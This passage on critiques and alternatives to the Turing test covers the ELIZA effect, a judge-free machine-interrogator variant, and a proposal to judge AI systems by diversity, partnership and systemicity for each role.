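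The ELIZA effect is a better argument against relying on casual impressions than against controlled tests. When Jones and Bergen's judges compared ELIZA with a real person, they correctly identified the person in most games. Dillon's point applies to both casual impressions and controlled tests, since even a perfect imitation of small talk would be little evidence of other abilities. Rapaport more mildly suggests asking whether a system passes many tests of this kind, consistently and before many judges.

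Gonçalves proposes a version of the test without people, in which a machine interrogator uses a collection of data to make up new, difficult questions for the system being tested. This would solve the problem of gullible judges and make it harder for a system to pass by having seen the questions in training. But the test would then measure ability rather than whether anyone takes the machine for a person.

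The August 2026 article in *Science* goes further and proposes judging AI from three standpoints, according to CHIA, a Cambridge research centre. "Diversity" concerns whether a system has the right strengths and weaknesses for a particular role, "partnership" whether working with it leaves people more capable or more dependent, and "systemicity" whether its use benefits society as a whole. Under this scheme, a system might be suitable for one role years before another, so a forecaster would need a separate date for each role.
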